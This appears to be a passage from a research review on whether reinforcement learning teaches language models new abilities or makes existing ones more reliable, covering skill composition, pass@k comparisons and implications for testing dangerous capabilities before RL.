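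A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuned smaller models on good texts that combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning. This suggests that combining skills is partly a general ability that a model can practise on one set of skills and use on another. The *Skill-Mix* scores from 2023 are weak evidence about today's reasoning models. A related test in mathematics can be compared with the product rule. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) built questions that each require two distinct skills, and found that models' success rates were close to the square of their success rates on an ordinary mathematics benchmark.

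### Observed scores and the product rule

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this comparison in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They linked pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first was a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem gives X = 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

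Most models scored lower on the pairs than the product of their accuracies on the two sets of problems, and the shortfall was much larger for smaller and cheaper models than for leading ones. The models could usually solve the second problem when it followed an unrelated one, but they had more trouble when they had to use the answer to the first problem, even if that answer was right. This suggests that the difficulty comes from moving between steps.

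The shortfall can be much larger for skills that a model has just learned. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models applied two newly trained skills with 88% to 100% accuracy when each skill was used in a separate call. When both were needed in a single call, mean accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%. The same skills usually combined well with operations that had appeared alongside them in training.

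| Test | Success on the parts | Product rule predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, Qwen3-1.7B (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) | 100% and 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Two facts, Llama-3.2-1B (same test) | 95% and 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Two new skills in one call (*When Skills Fail to Compose*) | Tested together, in separate calls | 88–100% | 0.9–6.4% |
| Two mathematical skills (*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, illustrative figures) | 50% each | 25% | About 25% |
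| Twenty web-service subtasks, GPT-5.5 (*APIFlow-Bench*) | 94.9% each | 35% | 72.7% |

The largest shortfalls occurred when small models had to combine the parts in one step. Models that could write out a solution or work through a task in stages came close to the prediction or exceeded it. However, most models in the test by Hosseini and colleagues fell short even though they wrote out their reasoning. The tests also differ in model size and grading, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

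Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning models on 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems joined together. The product rule, which multiplies a model's accuracies on the two separate problems, predicted its accuracy on individual pairs poorly. This does not establish that accuracy on the pairs was lower than the rule predicts, because their measure adds up deviations in both directions and they estimated each accuracy from only eight answers.

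Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, used the same pairs. Eight reasoning models solved both problems an average of 8.2% of the time in one attempt and 33.3% of the time with the largest number of attempts (128 for most models). But both answers had to fit within one length limit, and the prompts lacked the formatting the models were trained on. Four of the models also did much better on the second problem when the prompt included their answer to the first, although the two problems were unrelated. Much of the apparent failure to combine skills may therefore come from the prompts.

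### What an evaluator can use

An evaluator can use the design of these tests to measure the reliability of transitions. The evaluator tests the parts and the whole separately, then compares the success rate on the whole with the product of the success rates on the parts. The model should be allowed to write out its reasoning, because requiring an immediate answer would underestimate what it can do in practice.

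Base models are also harder to test. In *Composition Collapse*, base models gave consistent, correct answers to fewer than 15% of the questions about single facts, which left almost no cases in which to test combination. The low scores may partly reflect the question format, since base models have no training in following instructions. Khandelwal and Pavlick put ten solved examples in each prompt and could measure the gap in base models too. An evaluator who omitted such examples could wrongly conclude that a base model lacked component skills.

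Even a well-designed test measures only whether a model combines its skills now, not whether it would after RL. The SCAN networks got almost none of the new "jump" commands right, yet 32 training examples raised the best one's accuracy to 88.4%, and its original score did not indicate how quickly it would learn. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* notes that most research on compositional generalization uses supervised training or tightly controlled settings, and does not directly address how post-training changes the ability to combine skills. Measuring that change requires testing the same model before and after RL.

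## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If RL only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, the base model must already succeed occasionally at every task the model can do after RL. Evaluators could then find a dangerous ability before RL by having the base model attempt the whole task many times, without needing component tests. If RL also leads to successes that the base model would almost never reach, repeated attempts would miss some of them, and component tests might give a warning.

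If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, which researchers call sharpening, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls, because the model finds the same solutions more often and no new ones. If RL adds abilities, pass@k should rise even at large k.

### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, which other researchers had trained by RL with a reward only for a correct final answer. They also compared models trained for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. Each model answered each question up to 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark.

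The RL models were ahead at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the results for programming and pictures were similar. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

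Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's answers to two AIME problems. They concluded that the abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They argue that RL can reinforce only answers the model samples, which depend on what the base model already tends to produce. Answers far from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, supplies answers from outside the base model, and it raised pass@k at every k.

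Some of their results are less one-sided. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six RL methods and tested it on 821 new problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 was 69.1% before RL and between 67.0% and 69.7% after it. On an easier benchmark, all six methods slightly raised pass@256. Longer training with one method lowered pass@256 on the 821 problems from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450, although pass@1 continued to rise. Moderate RL therefore left the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts roughly unchanged, and only prolonged RL clearly reduced it.

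Later studies support the claim that most gains are in reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 RL models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers per problem. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and "reach". Reach is the RL model's score on problems the starting model got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems the RL model got wrong all eight times. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved.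 Sampling again or reading the answers confirmed only 3.5% of these apparent gains.

Under tight length limits, most of the improvement from RL came from the model finishing its answers. On problems where RL had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the base model scored 44% and the RL model 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the base model scored 80%. An evaluator who cuts off a base model's answers early could therefore wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

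### Formats, plans and execution

Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the data used to pretrain the base models in these comparisons. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format, with two in different styles of program code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on school mathematics problems and tracked which format the models used.

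The models quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others. In one run, a small model wrote 28% of its solutions in the more accurate of two code styles and 62% in the less accurate one before RL. It soon wrote almost entirely in the more accurate style. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the less accurate style in pretraining, the model settled on that style and ended with lower accuracy.

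In a model trained on all three sets, pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of RL, while pass@1 had risen. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some variety in the formats and kept pass@64 stable, with similar pass@1. The training settings therefore caused part of the narrowing. Zhao and colleagues also found that RL on simple problems improved results on some harder ones, so it did more than select a format for the practised questions.

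Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, asked which part of problem solving RL improves. They distinguished planning (choosing the sequence of steps), execution (carrying the steps out correctly) and verification (finding and correcting errors), but tested only planning and execution. They trained three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and sampled 64 answers to each test problem. Another language model checked whether each answer contained all the essential steps of the reference solution and, if so, whether it carried them out without error.

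RL improved execution in all three models and had a smaller effect on planning. It reduced elementary mistakes, such as claiming that a triangle has six sides, but did little to reduce errors in high-school mathematics. After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two previously unsolved problems in a subset of the training data and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit on solving new problems a "coverage wall".

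If RL generally improved only execution, it would do little for a model that has the component skills but cannot plan how to use them, which would count against the proposal to test component skills. But planning had little room to improve in this test, because the problems took three or four steps on average and even the smallest model planned most of them correctly. A long dangerous task would require much more planning.

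Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to infer a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then apply it. RL increased the number of solvable problems only slightly at first. The gain grew when the researchers removed misleading cues, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as much RL data. The limit on what RL adds can therefore depend on the task and the training data.

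### Gains on problems the original model failed

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports evidence that RL added new abilities to an agent that answers questions by searching large document collections. Each task can take many searches, and the agent must decide what to look for next and combine what it finds. The researchers gave GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, three rounds of RL on writing biomedical reports. They measured max@k, the best score among k attempts, which suits reports that can earn partial credit.

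Max@k rose at every k tested. After three rounds, the trained model's average score with one attempt matched the original model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the original's best of sixteen. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model to find an entity that meets several conditions, such as a physicist born in a particular city. They excluded from the RL data the questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The trained model answered 37.2% of these questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts.

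Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that an ability is new. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails sixteen times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so the original model might have solved some of these questions on a second set of attempts. Yue and colleagues usually saw the curves cross at larger k. Still, *KARL* is strong evidence that a modest number of attempts before RL can badly underestimate an agent's abilities. Its tasks are also more like long dangerous tasks than short mathematics problems are, because the agent has to choose each action based on earlier results.

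Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled much more heavily, with 1,024 answers per question. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. The number of questions solved at least once rose on some tests and fell on others:

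| Test | Model and RL data | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen, mathematics | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen, mathematics | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma, mathematics | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Programming contests | Qwen, mathematics | 238 of 377 | 240 of 377 |
| Programming contests | Qwen, mathematics and programming | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |
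| BoxNet | Qwen, mathematics | 34 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| BoxNet | Gemma, mathematics | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In BoxNet, a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, and neither base model succeeded often. One puzzle required moving three boxes, one of which had to pass through a neighbouring square first. Gemma failed it in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it in 749 of 1,024 afterwards, although its RL data contained only mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared one answer from before RL, which delivered one box, with one from after RL, which delivered all three.

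The researchers picked this one puzzle as an illustration, but it is the kind of case the proposal is about. Heavy sampling gave no warning of the later 73% success rate. Testing single deliveries might have given some warning, since the base model could evidently complete one.

The total can also hide gains and losses. After RL on data that included programming problems, Qwen solved 12 contest problems it hadn't solved before, but no longer solved 22 that it had. Before RL, it solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but afterwards every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. For an evaluator, the 12 gains matter more than the net loss of 10, because losing the ability to do one dangerous task doesn't reduce the danger of gaining the ability to do another.

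A model can solve more problems after RL without having learned new strategies. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among a fixed set of strategies can raise or lower the number of problems solved in a given number of attempts. They also compared 16 answers from before RL with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. Some of those strategies may have been available before RL but too rare to appear in 16 answers.

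Whether RL adds abilities also depends on the training method. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard RL narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while a model trained with a modified version lost the ability to solve 2.8% of problems and gained the ability to solve 6.3%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL directly to an early pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

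### Limits of pass@k as evidence

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would find a given answer about 64% of the time. Real models don't guess blindly, but the risk was serious enough for Yue and colleagues to read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. On AIME, five of six problems did, leaving out one unclear case. Passing a full set of program tests by luck is much harder, and the pass@k curves for programming crossed too. Guessing therefore does not explain the overall pattern, though it could explain results on individual problems.

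A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could have a true success rate as high as about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Changes in the number of solved problems can be equally uncertain. Of the four AIME problems behind Qwen's changes in the table, three depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. Cheng and colleagues calculated that differences at least as large would arise by chance half the time.

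In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) tested whether published crossings exceed sampling noise. A crossing counted only if the RL model was reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one qualified, and only narrowly. None did after correcting for the number of models tested. The result also depended on the length limit, with one model showing no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000.

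Some RL-trained models do fall behind their base models when both get many attempts at each problem. On 1,060 new problems with a generous length limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models reliably fell behind somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. One was ProRL, whose developers had reported that unusually long RL expanded what it could solve. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Chen Yang also ran RL four times on another small model and drew up to 4,096 answers per problem. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

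Results for individual problems show that RL improves performance on some hard problems and worsens it on others, although the average curve suggests that it does harm in general. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none, which raised the average success rate from 11% to 41%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL model would solve only one. The two models' average curves for this pair therefore cross, even though RL greatly improved the success rate on one problem.

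Across the models that Chen Yang studied, RL improved performance on hard problems on average. The losses at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, where the RL model kept giving the same wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that the effect of RL on pass@k depends on a problem's difficulty. An evaluator should therefore compare results problem by problem, because an average can fall while a dangerous task becomes much easier for the model.

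### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define the disagreement more precisely. They consider the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The practical limits matter because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some probability, so a base model could in principle produce almost any answer.

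Their mathematics shows how large a change elicitation can produce. Suppose RL maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, R(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let β be 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model is correct once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model would be correct about 69% of the time.

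An evaluator who drew 1,000 answers from that base model would see no success about 90% of the time. So even if RL only makes existing successes more frequent, heavy sampling can miss an ability that later becomes common. The formula describes an ideal end point, which RL would reach only if the model sampled the rare answer during training. But a large training run may sample far more answers than an evaluator could practically draw.

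Li and Liu distinguish two cases that matter most to an evaluator. In "tail reweighting", complete successes are rare but appear with enough attempts, and RL makes them common. In "barrier-crossing discovery", success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling cannot reliably complete. Such a model might perform each step when asked and still almost never complete the whole task. Li and Liu argue that rewards alone usually aren't enough in this case, and that the model needs something that changes how it generates attempts, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or interaction with tools.

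The definitions clarify the dispute but don't settle it. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support depends on the sampling budget and that there is no single way to measure it. Gemma's progress on the three-box puzzle counts as creation if the limit is 1,024 attempts, but it might count as elicitation at 100,000. So Yue and colleagues can be correct that RL stays within the base model's abilities, and the Databricks team can be correct that it goes beyond them, for the budget each used. Qu similarly argues that the question has no general answer without a description of the base model's state.

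How much an evaluator can learn by sampling a base model depends on how many attempts they can run. Most of the evidence from math problems suggests that sampling many times would reveal most of what ordinary RL later makes reliable. This evidence comes mainly from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from short problems with checkable answers. The BoxNet and *KARL* results suggest that sampling is less informative when success requires a long plan and the base model rarely completes one. Component tests could add the most information in those cases, if RL can teach the model to join the steps.

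## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to chain its skills?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a model to chain its skills in small, controlled experiments, as long as the RL problems themselves require chaining. Training each skill separately with RL has usually left the combined task almost as hard as before. The best-known experiment, by Yuan and colleagues, used text-editing functions and appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

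### Learning functions singly, then in pairs

Yuan and colleagues asked a model to predict what a short program does to a string of letters. They wrote 25 functions that each make one kind of change, such as removing the vowels or doubling every letter. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not have learned the names in pretraining or guessed from them what the functions do.

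Training had two stages. In the first, each prompt gave Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the definition of one function and asked what that function would output for a short string. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 examples that resulted. Without the definitions, the model had to remember what each function name stood for. This method is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on a model's own answers that have been checked as correct.

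For the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups. They trained the model on chains of functions from one group, rewarding it only when the final string was correct, and tested it on chains from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test, but had never practised chaining any of them.

One test item applies three functions to the string "htoek". The first removes the vowels, which gives "htk". The second doubles every letter, which gives "hhttkk", and the third alternates between lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK". A model trained only by RFT answered "hToEk", which alternates the case of the original string but skips the other two steps. After RL on single functions, a model answered "hTk", which skips the doubling. After RL on two-function chains, a model reached the right answer, but only after doubling the letters of the original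 string, vowels included, and repeating several steps.

These errors were typical. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on chains of two and near zero on longer chains. If chaining added no difficulty, 90% accuracy on each function would give 73% on chains of three. The model could apply the functions individually but had almost no ability to chain them.

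RL on two-function chains raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised chains of either length. After several rounds of RFT on the same problems, accuracy had reached only 15% on chains of two and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three, while RL reached 64% and 27% in the same comparison. Both methods use the model's own correct answers, but RL also makes wrong answers less likely and generates new answers much more often. The comparison does not show which of these differences matters.

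RL may partly have restored an ability that the first stage of training suppressed. Llama 3.1's earlier training presumably included plenty of nested functions in ordinary code, but the first stage used more than 100,000 examples that each ended after a single function, which could have taught the model to stop there. That can't be the whole explanation, because RFT on chains should also have taught it to continue. Still, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model on separate steps before testing it could similarly weaken its ability to join them.

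### More attempts and different errors

Yuan and colleagues also used their functions to test the claim that RL only reweights what a model can already do. On single functions and chains of two, the gap between the models before and after RL shrank as the number of attempts grew, which fits that claim, but on chains of three to six the gap widened. On chains of five, it was 4 percentage points at one attempt and about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed this effect because their benchmarks consisted largely of problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts.

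In the same results, the model could already solve most chains of two before RL if it had enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. RL then also improved the model's performance on longer chains that it had almost never completed. An evaluator who sampled only long chains would have had little warning of this improvement, but many attempts at chains of two would have revealed the beginnings of the ability.

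The researchers had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems to find out how the model's behaviour had changed. Models without RL on chains ignored the composition in more than half of their answers, for example by evaluating one function and stopping. In more than a third, they misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on chains of two, the model never ignored the composition. It solved 28% of the problems, and its most common error, at 55%, was applying a single function wrongly.

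That figure does not mean RL made the model worse at single functions. The classification counts a single-function error only if the model has understood the structure of the chain, so it never counts one for a model that ignores the structure. The remaining errors may also reflect unfamiliar inputs. Strings in single-function practice had at most ten letters, but some functions repeat or mirror a string, so a later function in a chain can receive a much longer one.

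### Using the ability on a different task

The transfer experiment matters most for safety. Yuan and colleagues trained a model by RFT on both the string functions and the basic skills of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). They then applied RL only to string problems.

Before RL, this model solved about 17% of three-number Countdown puzzles. RL on single string functions raised the figure to about 20%, while RL that included two-function chains raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on chains solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. A model trained on string chains but not on Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

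Developers use RL mostly on harmless problems, such as mathematics and programming. If the ability to chain skills transfers between domains, RL on these problems could enable a model to chain dangerous skills it already has. Removing dangerous tasks from the RL data would then offer limited protection. Component tests before RL would at least show in which dangerous domains the model has skills to chain.

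Two toy tasks and one small model give only modest support for this. The four-number score was still very low, and each test set had just 128 puzzles. RL on chains may also have taught the model to write longer and more careful solutions, which would help with Countdown even without a general ability to chain. RL on single functions only partly controls for this, because long solutions help less on those problems.

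The evidence that component skills are a prerequisite is also weaker than it appears. Llama 3.1 could surely add and subtract before any of this training, so the model that failed completely may have lacked practice with the puzzle or its answer format, rather than arithmetic skill. In their conference abstract, Yuan and colleagues say that the model had no RL on combined problems in the second task, but not what it had learned about such problems from supervised training.

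Other results make transfer more plausible. In the BoxNet experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, RL on mathematics alone made a model much better at planning how to move boxes. Yuan and colleagues point to reports that RL on logic puzzles improved models' performance in mathematics, and suggest that pretraining had already supplied the mathematical skills needed. None of these experiments tested a dangerous domain, where the component skills might be rarer or less reliable.

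### Practising the parts or the whole

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* tests the same idea with facts instead of functions. The researchers invented biographies and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two component skills: recalling facts from its training and reading new facts in the prompt. The composite task requires both. For example, a question might ask what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the partner and the partner's occupation.

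SFT directly on composite questions mostly taught the model particular sequences of relations, such as from business partner to occupation. Its accuracy was 90% on familiar sequences, 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, and only 18% when a sequence contained a relation that had never appeared in the training questions. An appendix gives the last figure as 8%.

After SFT on the two component skills, the model scored 35% on questions with familiar sequences and 24% on those with a new relation. RL on 12,800 composite questions then raised the scores to 73% and 51%. In another version, the researchers moved a fifth of the component examples from SFT to RL and used no composite questions, and the model scored about 28% on both kinds of question.

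| Composite task | Before RL | After RL on separate skills | After RL that included combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of three string functions (Yuan and colleagues) | About 5% | Near zero | About 30% |
| Three-number Countdown, with RL only on strings (same study) | About 17% | About 20% | About 35% |
| Recalled and new facts, familiar sequences (*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*) | 35% | 28% | 73% |
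| Recalled and new facts, with a new relation (same study) | 24% | 28% | 51% |

As in the string experiment, RL changed where the model went wrong. Before RL, 86% of its errors came from reading the prompt; afterwards, 70% came from recalling facts. The first error also came later, typically almost three-quarters of the way along the sequence rather than less than a fifth. The model could now combine its two sources of information but sometimes lacked a fact near the end.

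*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* concludes that RL is necessary for this kind of generalization, but one of its comparisons suggests otherwise. SFT on a mixture of both component tasks and the composite task reached 43% on questions with a new relation, without RL. That is closer to the 51% with RL than to the 18% from SFT on composite questions alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the component and composite tasks together, whether by SFT or RL.

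Practice on combined tasks also mattered in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which used operations on data structures. For example, a model might be given the list 1, 2, 3 and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, then 2, 4, 3, and finally 2, 5, 4, 3. The researchers used RL to train one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another copy on chains. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30.

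RL on single operations helped slightly on chains that repeated one operation. It helped little or not at all on chains that mixed insertions and deletions at random, and no advantage over the original model appeared as the number of switches between operations increased. RL on chains improved performance on mixed chains and did about as well as single-operation RL on single operations. Two models from other families, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same asymmetry.

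The largest gap appeared in tasks where a calculation splits into branches whose results the model must later combine. All the models were nearly perfect on the single steps of these tasks. But as the problems grew, the model trained with RL on single steps soon fell almost to zero accuracy on the whole task. The model trained with RL on whole tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped steeply. An evaluator who saw only the component scores could not have told which model would do better on the whole task.

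The same study explains mathematically how good component scores can coexist with failure on the chain. It proves that

P(failure on the chain) ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single steps as they occur in component training, and C measures how poorly that training covers the situations that arise within a chain. If the coverage is perfect, C equals the number of steps, so an error rate of 1% allows at most a 20% failure rate on a chain of twenty. Now suppose that every chain contains one particular situation, such as a deletion from an unusually long list, which makes up only one in a thousand component examples. A model that always fails in that situation and never elsewhere would score 99.9% on the components and fail every chain.

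The bound holds for a general error rate, so it applies to an evaluator's test questions as well as to training data. Component tests should therefore use inputs like those earlier steps of the real task would produce. Clean, short inputs could miss the situations that make the chain fail.

Learning transfers more easily from chains to single steps because every chain begins with a single step. If a model can't recover from an early error, it must usually get the first step right to usually complete the chain. The proof also assumes that the first steps of the chains resemble the single steps in the test.

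A pilot with software tools showed a similar asymmetry. RL on requests that needed one function call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while RL on requests that needed several improved performance on both. This is limited evidence about chaining, because the requests came from the "parallel" parts of the benchmark, where calls generally don't depend on one another's results.

### Why studies of separate practice disagree

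*OMEGA* also found that RL on separate skills did little to help a model combine them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills, using 1,000 problems for each experiment. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. One test problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. RL did not improve performance on this combination.

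Yuan and colleagues attribute such results to training that never rewards combining skills. Their own model also failed on chains after RL on single functions, which fits this explanation. But *OMEGA* uses combined problems chosen so that a model could not solve them by applying one skill and then the other. In the polynomial problem, the model had to see that an idea about whole numbers also applies to polynomials, which is closer to finding a new method than to carrying out a chain.

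Some of the component skills in *OMEGA* also remained weak. RL raised accuracy on one type of pattern-matching problem only from 6% to 22%, so a model could hardly do much better than that on a combination that required this skill. For the two most successful pairs of skills, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 percentage points. Replacing one skill in a pair with a related one reduced the gain substantially, and replacing both often eliminated it. Practicing skills separately can therefore help with some combinations, mainly when the skills are closely related.

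A 2026 study of coding agents reported a clearer benefit, in that RL on five component skills also improved performance on composite tasks. The product rule could explain why this differs from the other results, since better components greatly help a model that already joins steps reliably but do little for one that almost never joins them. Coding models usually see many complete programming tasks during training, so they probably start with some ability to join steps, whereas the Llama model in the string experiment had never seen one of its functions used inside another.

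This means RL on separate skills can make a model more dangerous without teaching it to chain them, and researchers can mistake better components for better chaining. *TimeThink* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about data that change over time. It reports that RL raised scores on component skills by 0.10 and on one group of composite questions by 0.18. It argues that better components alone could not raise the composite score by more than the component scores rose, so RL must have taught the model to combine them.

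But multiplication can produce such a difference. Raising each of two skills from 0.8 to 0.9 raises their product from 0.64 to 0.81, a gain of 0.17. Another group of composite questions gained only 0.04, although its component skills had improved about as much as the first group's, which is better evidence of a new ability to combine skills. Even this comparison depends on how many skills each question required and how good the model was at them before RL.

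*Composition-RL* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary mathematics that training on combined tasks also helps with longer combinations. It joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. RL on these pairs gave higher accuracy on chains of three problems than RL on the original problems, and it also improved scores on standard tests. During training, the models became steadily better at finding the first answer, although the reward depended only on the second.

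### Where the first successes come from

RL on chains can also fail. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each part uses an earlier answer. When the SFT data included two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts improved performance substantially. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, even though the models could solve the parts separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues, who used no examples of chains before RL.

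*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure with string functions. Direct RL on chains of four functions left accuracy below 3%. After some supervised training on chains, accuracy reached about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as much training as direct RL. On an easier set of functions that don't change the string's length, accuracy rose to 48% after supervised training and 61% after RL.

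The length of the first practice problems probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began RL with chains of two, which their model sometimes solved without any examples. The models in the other two studies had to begin with problems of at least three parts, so they presumably almost never produced a correct answer for RL to reinforce. Once a model can complete short chains, practicing them can help it learn to complete longer ones.

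A developer's ordinary training would usually meet this condition. Mid-training and SFT data contain many multi-step worked solutions, and RL problems vary in difficulty. A model might therefore learn to chain skills by solving easy problems, even if it has never completed a long dangerous task. It is harder for an evaluator to determine whether that ability would extend to the skills a dangerous task needs.

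In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to explain what RL learns from such early successes. They distinguish skills, which are single operations, from routing, which determines where each intermediate result goes next. When a model solves two equations, for example, substitution is a skill, and routing sends the expression for x from the first equation to the second. The worked solutions used in SFT may show a skill and its routing only in fixed combinations, so a model can imitate the whole solution without learning that it could use the parts separately.

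RL produces varied attempts, and their scores can reveal which parts matter. Suppose a model passes an earlier result to the right place in a fraction p of its attempts, and that doing so raises its chance of success by Δ. Among the successful attempts, this behaviour is more common than it was overall by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

If p is 10%, and the model succeeds 50% of the time with the correct routing and 5% without it, its overall success rate is 9.5%. Correct routing appears in about 53% of successful attempts, so RL would strongly reinforce it. If either p or Δ is zero, the expression is zero, and RL has nothing to reinforce. Δ could be zero, for instance, because the model is so poor at the remaining steps that good routing never leads to a correct answer.

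The formula suggests one reason a model might need component skills before RL can teach it to chain them. If those skills are weak, even attempts that join the steps correctly tend to fail, so RL gets little information about which way of joining them works. Stronger skills make the benefit of joining the steps correctly easier to detect. This argument concerns how fast RL can learn from rewards, and it does not guarantee that the learned way of joining steps will work with new skills.

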